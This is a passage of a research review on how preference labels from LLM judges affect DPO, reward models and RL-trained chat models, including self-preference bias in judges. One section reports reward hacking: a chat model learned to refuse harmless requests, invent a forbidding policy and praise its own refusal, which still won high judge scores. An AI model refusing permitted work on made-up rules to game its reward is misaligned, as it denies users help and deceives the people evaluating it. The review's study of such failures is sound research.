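The simplest prompt worked best. The model trained with the most elaborate one scored about three points lower, a gap several times the spread between the five labellers in Tülu 3. All six prompts still produced a much better model than no preference training. He, Zhang and colleagues suspect that showing the labeller two responses at once overloads its context and that detailed checklists narrow its judgement. In contrast, Cui and colleagues thought that seeing the responses side by side might have helped in UltraFeedback.

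How the pipeline extracted the score also mattered. Taking the labeller's single most likely score beat the average of five sampled scores by 1.9 points and a probability-weighted score by 1.4. This is surprising, because averaging should reduce random errors. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that sampling added noise. Another possible explanation is that the scores also determine which responses go into a pair, so changing the scoring method changes the pairs as well as the labels.

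When the team combined its improvements one by one, better labelling added 1.78 points. Better selection of what to label added more, with 1.07 points from prompts and 2.46 from response pairs.

### When weak labels are enough

DPO can work without a labeller if one response reliably comes from a better model than the other. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) always marked Qwen 2.5 3B's response to each Tülu 3 prompt as chosen and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as rejected. On average, the 3B model was about as good as the 8B model they wanted to improve, and the 1.5B model was much worse.

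| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 dataset, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Comparing the two middle rows is effectively a direct test of label accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with the rule "the larger model wins" on 80.5% of pairs, so the two training sets had opposite labels for about one pair in five, yet the average scores differed by only half a point. Scores on individual benchmarks differed more, and in both directions. GPT-4o's labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4 and lowered the score on MATH, a mathematics test, from 42.6 to 40.6.

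Geng and colleagues attribute the result to the contrast within each pair, which they call the delta. They isolated its effect in a smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, which initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. When they trained the model with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, the average rose to 81, far beyond anything in the data. With the labels reversed, the average moved the other way, to 1.1, and with three headings on both sides it stayed at about 6. When they instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the three-heading responses, the average fell to 4.4.

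The experiment also points to a risk, because a labeller that consistently prefers the response with one more heading could lead a model to use many more headings. In real data, though, the preference would be weaker and mixed with others.

A proof for a simplified case gives conditions under which weak pairs help. A student model learns to favour the answers of one teacher over those of a weaker one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the favoured teacher and the weaker teacher match a perfect classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. Training improves the student with high probability if

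$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\omega$$

where $\omega$ measures how far the errors in the teachers' contrast point in the same direction as the student's own errors. The proof also requires enough dimensions and a suitable length of training.

If $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and $\alpha_r = 0.4$ (accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 63%), the left side is 0.036, and the two weaker teachers can improve the student as long as $\omega$ is below 0.045. Unrelated errors rarely overlap that much in a model with many dimensions. Errors that the teachers and student share would raise $\omega$ and could reverse the effect, so in this simplified setting too, the direction of the errors matters more than their number.

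Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought no further improvement. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than it was before training. Both responses in these pairs were far better than the trained model's own, and the team suspects that training lowered the probability of the good behaviour found in both.

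The recipe also does not suit every kind of training. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing pairs and trained a chat model and a reward model on each dataset. All the methods used a language model's ratings except the fixed Qwen pairs, which need no labels. The table shows the gain in points over the untrained model on four chat-model benchmarks and on RewardBench 2.

| Choice of pair | Chat model | Reward model |
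|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two that probably rank near the top | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Best and worst of 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Widest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The fixed Qwen pairs were the best data for the chat model and by far the worst for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. If Qwen3 32B's response is preferred in every training pair, a reward model can score well in training by recognising that model's style, which helps little when it scores responses from other models. In the terms used above, every trait of the larger Qwen model earns a bonus. DeltaUCB predicts the quality of each response and pairs those that could differ most. This also creates a strong contrast, but the responses come from varied models and a labeller decides each pair.

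In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained very small labellers, of 125 million and 500 million parameters, on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and had them label the rest. These labellers matched the human labels on about 65% of pairs. The method gives each pair a weight of $2\sigma(d) - 1$, where $d$ is the difference between the labeller's two scores. A difference of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.20 and a difference of 2 gives 0.76, so doubtful labels have little influence on training.

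The test measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above that of the same model before DPO. Across three versions of a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and two pairs of models, training on all the human labels gave an average of 68.0%. Training on only the 30% of pairs the labeller was most confident about gave 68.5%, and training on all its labels with weights gave 72.3%. The filtered labels did better than the human ones on some datasets and worse on others.

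Random errors are a plausible explanation, because discarding doubtful pairs removes many of the wrong labels and keeps the pairs with the most contrast. However, filtering by confidence does not protect against bias, because a labeller that favours long responses will also be more confident when the longer response wins.

Afzali and colleagues also tested an older way of training the small labeller, whose labels then matched people's on only about 53% of pairs in the combined dataset. Flipping 47% of labels at random would turn a 70% preference into 51%. Yet a 14B Qwen model trained on such labels scored 81.4%, compared with 78.8% for one trained on human labels. This raises doubts about the measure, because labels with so little information about human preferences should not lead to a higher score than human labels.

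Differences in the starting models may explain why weak labels appeared to surpass human ones. Before DPO, each model learned to imitate the responses marked as chosen by its own set of labels, and the test then measured improvement over that starting model. Poor labels could produce a weaker starting model, which is easier to improve on. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the study is better evidence for weighting by confidence than for an advantage of weak labels over human ones.

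### When better labels help

The evidence that label quality matters is stronger for reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of their Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline, in which human gold labels guide the labelling models. For each pair in the pool, a language model first notes the task type, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a good response needs, and how to judge that pair. People check and edit the notes for the gold pairs.

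For each gold pair the reward model got wrong, the pipeline fetches eight similar pairs to label next. For each one it got right with probability $p$, the pipeline fetches $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which gives four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. This concentrates labelling where the reward model is weak, so it may catch patterns of error that random sampling would miss.

To measure the effect, the team used only the first round and added public preference pairs to a small starting set. When language models filtered the added pairs without human guidance, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Adding similar gold examples to the prompt raised the score by another 0.9 points. When people filtered the pairs, the score rose by 2.3 points.

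A further test suggests that how carefully the pairs were labelled mattered more than whether a person or a model labelled them. People who saw only the conversation and the two responses did barely better than unguided models, raising the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the notes on each pair they raised it to 72.1, and with search engines, language models and code execution to 74.2.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve the score over the starting set, while adding filtered pairs kept raising it. Systematic errors in the original labels could explain this, but so could redundant or uninformative pairs. In the final version, the team also reversed the labels of 14 million pairs that the pipeline had rejected and added them to the training data. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that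 most of the rejected labels had been wrong by the benchmarks' standards. However, the data came from more than 40 public sources, so overlap with the benchmarks could have inflated both scores.

These tests measure how well a reward model picks the better of two given responses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the chat models trained with a reward model's scores. The researchers used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It labelled the data for training smaller Qwen3 classifiers, which scored each response from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained chat models for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with these scores as the reward, and gpt-oss-120b judged the results.

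Some classifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and others answered directly. The table shows their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, alongside the chat models' results.

| Classifier | Agreement | Chat models' score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct answer | 0.878 | Rises, then collapses |
| 14B, direct answer with written criteria | 0.897 | Rises, then collapses |
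| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.860 | Rises, then collapses |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | Keeps rising |

In nearly every case, the chat models ended with almost the highest possible reward from the classifier they trained against. With direct-answer classifiers, the models' quality, as rated by gpt-oss-120b, fell at the same time, a failure known as reward hacking. Larger direct-answer classifiers delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A classifier's agreement on a fixed set of responses did not predict whether it would fail in this way, since the classifier with the highest agreement in the table failed and the one with the lowest did not.

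Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs of an apparently successful Llama 3.1 8B model, trained with the 4B reasoning classifier, and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. It claimed that a policy forbade them, invented the policy's text, and added a note praising its own refusal. When asked for an essay on good habits, it replied that it could not write essays. These refusals earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b, and rewriting the grading instructions to forbid the trick did not stop it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 as evaluator preferred the same model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

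The reasoning classifiers had therefore copied gpt-oss-120b closely enough to pass on its blind spot. A classifier that matches its labeller more closely exposes the chat model to fewer of the classifier's own mistakes, but it still passes on the labeller's mistakes.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report results in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that seem at first to contradict this. They trained a 32B Qwen3 model on Reddit users' votes for short stories and used its judgements as the standard. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models on its labels and used them as labellers for online DPO, in which the chat model keeps writing new pairs for labelling as it trains. At every size, labellers that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than those that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight settings, the labellers that answered directly produced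 the chat model with the higher peak rating from the standard model.

The two studies differ in how the reasoning arose. Raychev and colleagues' labellers developed theirs by trial and error, rewarded only for correct verdicts. The classifiers that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the same way also failed, and only those that had studied the reference model's own reasoning succeeded. The standard in the story-writing study answered directly, so it had no reasoning to copy. In both cases, the most useful training signal came from models that reached verdicts in a similar way to the standard. This makes the result less certain as evidence about quality. A different evaluator compared 80 pairs of stories from the two types of training and preferred the direct-answer version in 42, close to an even split.

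Labeller accuracy made some difference in the story-writing study. The chat model reached a peak rating of 961 with a 4B direct-answer labeller trained on the standard's labels, compared with 476 with the same labeller without that training. Increasing the labeller's size also generally helped, even when the labeller was already larger than the chat model. But near the top of the accuracy range, higher accuracy no longer reliably led to a better chat model. One labeller produced better results at an intermediate stage of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than later, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

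### Why the results differ

The labellers in Tülu 3 all judged the same responses, which limits how much their training sets can differ. When one response is clearly better, nearly any competent labeller chooses it. Melikidze and colleagues varied the pairs instead, and the chat model's average gain ranged from 1.6 to 13.7 points. That range is many times wider than the range across the five Tülu 3 labellers, although the two studies differ in size and benchmarks.

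Competent labellers may also be too similar for the choice between them to matter. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset of legal answers labelled by gpt-oss-120b. As a test of how much the choice of labeller mattered, three models from other developers, including Gemma 4 31B, rated all 2,400 responses again. The preference pairs rebuilt from their ratings were largely the same as the original pairs. But 86% of the responses were fully supported by their sources, so the labellers had little to disagree about on that criterion.

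Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because Geng and colleagues' two sets of labels differed on a fifth of the pairs and still gave nearly the same average. Labellers also do not all favour the same features, so Hou and colleagues advise developers to decide which biases they can accept before choosing a labeller.

The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining differences. Knowledge tests such as MMLU mostly measure what the model learned before preference training. In Tülu 3, MMLU scores varied by only 0.5 points, while AlpacaEval 2 scores varied by 2.9. The AIR results partly fit this pattern. Changing the labelling prompt moved scores by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard, where an evaluator compares responses, and by 0.7 on the Eurus tests of mathematics, code and reasoning. But scores on LiveBench, which has checkable answers, moved by 3.5 points, and four of the six prompts left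 the model below its starting score. An average over many tests can therefore hide both a change in style and a loss of ability. A test that responds strongly to the labels is not necessarily a better guide, as the Arena-Hard score of the model that refused to write essays shows.

Whether inaccurate labels have no effect or cause collapse probably depends most on how hard the chat model optimises against them. DPO on a fixed dataset makes one or a few passes over responses that other models wrote, so the labeller never scores the chat model's own responses. In reinforcement learning and online DPO, the chat model's own responses are scored thousands of times during training, and whatever earns an undeserved reward becomes more common.

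A small bias in a classifier can have a large effect when responses are optimized against its score. If the classifier adds 0.4 to a response's score for each bullet point, one extra bullet point gives an otherwise equal response a 60% chance of winning. Ten extra bullet points add 4.0 and raise the chance to 98%. The same bias would have looked nearly harmless on the original pairs, where responses differed by one or two bullet points.

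The length of the chat model's training can reverse the ranking of two labellers. Raychev and colleagues compared a trained 4B reasoning labeller with the same model before that training. The chat model that learned from the trained labeller peaked much higher, at a rating of 803. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the one that learned from the untrained labeller was at 542.

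## Self-preference in labellers that judge their own text

A labeller's errors can depend on a response's author, just as they can depend on its length. A labeller with self-preference overrates its own responses, and one with family preference overrates text from other models in its family.

The obvious measure of self-preference is the self-win rate, the share of pairs on which a labeller picks its own response over another model's. By itself, this rate proves nothing, because a model that writes better responses should pick them more often. In the terms of the Bradley-Terry model,

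$$P(\text{own response wins}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

where $\delta$ is how much better the labeller's response really is and $b$ is the bonus it gives its own text. A self-win rate of 73% fits a better writer without bias ($\delta = 1$, $b = 0$) exactly as well as an average writer with a strong bias ($\delta = 0$, $b = 1$).

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judge both models' responses. Qwen preferred its own responses 52.3% of the time, Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time, and a panel of three unrelated models preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Compared with the panel, Qwen if anything underrated its own responses, even though it preferred them more often than Llama did.

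*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same doubt. It tested how seven models respond to prompts that pose risks to children. Three models graded the responses, with Claude Opus 4.6 carrying 70% of the weight. Claude Fable 5 did best, failing on 2.3% of prompts, and GPT-5.4 did worst, failing on 58.0%. The ranking may be fair. The team chose the weights to match human labels, and on held-out responses the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.52). But the panel's kappa covers all the models together, so it can't show whether the remaining errors favour Claude.

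### Estimating merit separately

Human labels are the most direct check on a response's merit. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used them to test eight chat models from 2023, with data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses. When users preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When users preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Three models had a negative difference, meaning they agreed with users less often when users preferred the model's own response.

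Part of that difference would probably arise without any bias. Users preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so the few it lost were probably close in quality, and any labeller would agree with users less often on such pairs.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers, so that judging the responses didn't depend on taste. They kept only the pairs in which exactly one response was correct. They call a labeller's preference for its own response legitimate when that response is correct and harmful when it is wrong. The method works for mathematics, code and factual questions, but not for the open-ended requests that make up much preference data.

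For open-ended requests, a panel of unrelated models can substitute for human annotators. Chen, Wang and colleagues subtract the panel's win rate from the labeller's self-win rate and call the result the DBG score. In the Qwen example, the score is 52.3 − 54.5, or −2.2 points. The panel consisted of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

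A high DBG score can still reflect poor judgement rather than bias. A labeller that guesses at random picks its own response half the time. If the panel prefers that response only 8% of the time, the score is 42 points even though the labeller has no preference for its own text. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14B version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the 0.5B model may have been unable to tell good responses from bad ones.

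### Comparing labellers on the same responses

When several labellers judge the same responses, the quality of the responses can't explain differences between their verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this design with four open model families from 2024. A labeller from each family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No labeller saw its own text, so the experiment measured only the labellers' preference for their own families. A response scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order.

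The table shows two ways to analyse the results. The first compares the average score a labeller gives its own family with the average it gives the other three families. The second compares the labeller's average score for its own family with the average the other three labellers give that same family.

| Family | Score from its own labeller | Same labeller's score for other families | Difference | Score from the other labellers | Difference |
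|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi labellers favour their own families equally in the second comparison, which holds the responses fixed. In the first comparison, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks unbiased because the panel rated Qwen's responses the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

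The algebra shows why. Let labeller $j$ give family $c$ an average score of

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + s_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $s_c$ is the general strength of the family's responses and $\gamma_{jc}$ is whatever is specific to that labeller and family. With four families, the first comparison gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(s_f + \gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$ and the second gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. Only the second is free of strength.

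The second comparison has a smaller flaw. Every point a labeller gives its own family is taken from the other families, which lowers their baselines. If one labeller gave its own family nine extra points out of 100 and the other three were fair, each fair labeller would still seem to favour its own family by one point. This could explain some of Llama's 3.3 points.

Awuni and colleagues also ran a regression to predict a response's score from whether it shares the labeller's family. Being from the same family multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.3, and this barely changed when they added measures of quality, length and similarity of style. Adding human verdicts did not weaken the effect either, on the 248 pairs where two annotators agreed. Three annotators had labelled pairs, but the team excluded one for poor-quality work and the other two agreed on only two-thirds of the items, so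 small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

Developers who ask a labeller about specific traits can run a similar test. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) describe a toolkit in which a language model marks which of two responses shows more of a trait, such as politeness or confidence. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 40 traits in nearly 5,000 pairs, each containing a response from one of ten models and a response from GPT-4o. For each model and trait, they calculated a strength between −1 and 1 by multiplying kappa by the share of pairs to which the trait applied.

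The use of bold and italic text illustrates the method, which is called difference in differences. For the four Claude models, the strengths from Gemini were on average 0.14 lower than those from Claude Haiku. This gap could arise simply because the two labellers understand the trait differently. But for the three GPT models, which are related to neither labeller, the strengths from Gemini were 0.11 higher. Subtracting the GPT gap from the Claude gap leaves −0.25, which is specific to the Claude models.

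Across all 40 traits, the average effects pointed towards family preference but were tiny, at 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude. Effects on individual traits were much larger, averaging 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude when direction is ignored, and reaching 0.54 for "provides conclusions without full reasoning". Findeis and colleagues leave the cause open, because two labellers may read a trait differently in a way that happens to match one family's style. A developer who labels by a single narrow criterion could therefore see a much larger shift than the overall averages suggest.

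### Proposed causes

An early explanation was that models recognise their own writing and favour it for that reason. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this on news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on this task with 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, fell on the same line.

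The correlation does not establish a cause. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have pushed both measures away from 50%. The experiment had no human judgments of the same summaries, so some of the preference may have reflected real differences in quality.

In another test, Panickssery and colleagues told the models who had written each summary and sometimes swapped the names. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. In a review of later work, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reports that a "self" label alone also shifted scores in an experiment by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. He also reports that two other studies found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Labelling pipelines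 can leave out the names, and self-recognition then looks like a weak explanation of self-preference for most models.

A second account replaces recognition with familiarity. It relies on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in response $y$, and $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as hard as guessing among four equally likely options. Models usually predict their own text well, so a labeller that favours predictable text would favour its own text even without recognising it.

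Wataoka and colleagues sorted Chatbot Arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses and compared the labellers' choices with users' choices at each level. Most of the models favoured the response with lower perplexity, and four of them did so clearly more than users did. For four of the six models tested, the results were much the same whether or not the pair contained the labeller's own text, which suggests that the preference depended on familiarity rather than authorship. GPT-4, the most biased model in the study, was not included in this analysis because its developer did not provide the necessary probabilities.

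Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern between families. The average perplexity of a response was about 2 for labellers in the same family as the model that wrote it and about 4 for other labellers. When they added this difference in familiarity to the regression, the odds ratio for sharing a family fell from 1.35 to 1.12 but remained statistically significant. They warn against treating the drop as the share of the bias caused by familiarity, since predictable text may also be better. A cleaner experiment would change how predictable a response is while keeping its quality the same.

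Chen, Wang and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in each pair in the same style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of judges. In an "attractive" style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In a humorous style, the score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Style therefore seems to account for a good part of the preference, although rewriting may also remove real differences in writing quality.

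After the same team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on identical chat data, their DBG scores were only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of scores for comparison, 10.5 and 2.1 in one place and 6.1 and 7.6 in another, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop makes sense because a labeller has more difficulty telling two models apart when they have learned to write alike. Training data, style and perplexity are probably connected, since shared data produces a shared style, which makes the text easy to predict.

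### How much of the bias is real

When questions have checkable answers, strong models that prefer their own answer are usually right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. On mathematics, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B picked its own, that choice was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the best Llama model. On code and factual questions, the rates for both models were between 81% and 89%.

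The results look much worse in the harmful cases, where the labeller's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right. Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer in 86% of these cases in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models tended to pick their own answer in these cases more often than weaker ones.

The two results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a labeller has the right answer in 90 pairs and its rival has it in the other 10. If the labeller picks its own answer in 89 of the 90 and in 9 of the 10, then 91% of its choices in its own favour are legitimate, but it mislabels 9 of the 10 pairs in which it was wrong. A model trained on those 9 pairs would learn the labeller's misconceptions.

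Whether this deserves the name self-preference is another matter. A model that got a question wrong may be bad at judging any answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases in which the labeller's response was worse than its rival's and replaced it with another model's response that was also worse than the same rival's. Self-preference is then the difference

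$$T = \mathbb{E}\big[s(o_{\text{own}}, o_{\text{rival}}) - s(o_{\text{other}}, o_{\text{rival}})\big]$$

where $s$ is the probability of choosing the first response over the second. If the labeller chooses its own bad answer 40% of the time and another model's bad answer 38% of the time, only two points count as self-preference.

The team repeated four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured bias remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of these results.

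| Labeller and task | Chose its own worse response | Excess over the control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 43.5% | +22.9 |

On the summaries, which come from a rerun of the self-recognition study, GPT-4 was less likely to choose an inferior summary if it had written the summary itself than if another model had. Elsewhere the average is low, but some effects are substantial, especially in some of the larger models. The control may also remove too much, because if some replacement responses came from the labeller's own family, subtracting them would remove family preference along with poor judgement. The test uses only responses that are worse than their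 rivals, so it reveals little about pairs of equal quality.

The cause of a wrong label matters even to someone who only needs correct labels, because it affects what would help. If the labeller prefers its own text, an unrelated labeller could correct that, but if it can't judge the question, another model of similar ability will probably make the same mistakes.

Żatuchin's reanalysis also found little self-preference. He used data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had produced the model-written descriptions, so he could test whether each had an extra preference for its own. All five preferred model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77–95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. But a model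 chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the appeal of the text and the model's general habits predicted. When Żatuchin shuffled which model counted as the author, 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave a difference at least as large.

The study would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points, and its data put the likely upper limit at about four. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The larger problem for labelling is that every pair compared a model's text with a person's. In most preference data both responses come from models, so a shared preference for model-written text cancels out, and smaller differences between models could matter more.

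Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied that kind of pair and found large effects in both directions. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. The team kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 and counted how often each labeller picked its own response in both presentation orders. As a baseline, they counted how often it picked a given response in both orders when neither response was its own.

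| Labeller | Picked its own response | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not more neutral.

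These figures probably reflect more than self-preference. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when rating the same response, so many pairs of responses scored within 0.25 points of each other may not have been equal in quality. The baseline counts each outside pair in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the labeller gave the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for order effects but not for style, so a labeller that prefers and writes long answers will still appear to prefer itself. The preference data would be biased in the same way, though, because the labeller's own responses would win more often than their quality justifies.

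These studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Roytburg and colleagues show that errors on hard questions account for most of the older evidence, and Żatuchin shows that models share a preference for model-written text. Neither result rules out self-preference when a labeller compares two good chat responses from different models. Yang and colleagues found large effects in such comparisons, and Awuni and colleagues found smaller ones with a design that accounts better for response quality. There is fairly strong evidence that some labellers favour their own or their family's text in these comparisons, but weak evidence that all models do.

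### Which preference pairs are most exposed

Self-preference affects near-ties the most. Suppose a labeller gives text from its own family a bonus of 0.3 in log-odds, close to the coefficient in Awuni and colleagues' regression. If the two responses are equally good, the bonus raises the family's chance of winning from 50% to 57%. If the family's response would already have won 95% of the time, its chance rises only to 96%. Self-preference therefore changes more labels in a pipeline that draws all its responses from similarly capable models than in one that pairs strong models with weak ones.

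Tasks without a checkable answer are also more prone to self-preference. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, the control removed nearly 99% of the apparent bias in mathematics and 89% in code, but only 79% in chat and 68% on questions about common falsehoods. Factual multiple-choice questions were an exception, because they have checkable answers but several large models still favoured their own wrong ones.

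Family preference also requires that exactly one response in the pair come from the labeller's family, because otherwise it favours neither response. Even such a pair is not always affected, since Mukherjee and colleagues found no self-preference in the health dataset described earlier.

Estimates of family preference in open-ended tasks mostly range from about 3 to 12 points. The lower estimates come from Awuni and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), which compared each model's ratings of medical answers with the average rating from unrelated models. Żatuchin reports advantages of 6.6 points for sibling models in the GPT family and 11.5 points in the Gemma family. He also cites an instruction-following test, in which a program checked the answers, that found no self-preference in four families but could not rule out effects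 below 13 points. Yang and colleagues found that individual models vary far more than these averages, so a developer can't assume even the direction of a new labeller's bias. Most of the labellers in these studies date from 2024 or 2025.

The share of labels that self-preference changes depends on how often the labeller's family appears in the data. If a pipeline picks two responses at random from 22 models, the number of outside models in the Tülu 3 pool, any one model appears in about 9% of pairs. A seven-point preference for that model's text would then change about 0.6% of all labels, far less than the share on which a labeller ordinarily disagrees with people. If every pair contained one response from the labeller's family, the same preference would change 7% of labels, all in that family's favour.

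## How a labeller's leanings pass into the classifier

According to the earlier formula for systematic errors, a classifier trained on a biased labeller's choices should learn the bias too. It is hard to tell whether this happens in practice, because a classifier's leanings can also come from the generators and its own base model.

If one generator writes most of the winning responses, the classifier may learn to reward that generator's style, as probably happened with the fixed Qwen pairs. The classifier's base model also assigns higher probability to some words and styles before preference training, which may not remove that bias. Suppose a reward model built on Llama is trained on responses that Llama models wrote and another Llama model labelled. If it then ranks Llama text highly, the cause could be the base model, the models that wrote the responses, or the labeller.

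### From a skew in the labels to a skew in the classifier

The clearest link between labels and leanings concerns features of the text rather than who wrote it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one response in a pair used lists, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

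The team then tested four reward models trained on that collection, two built on Gemma and two on Llama. To make each test pair, GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. On jargon and on vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs.

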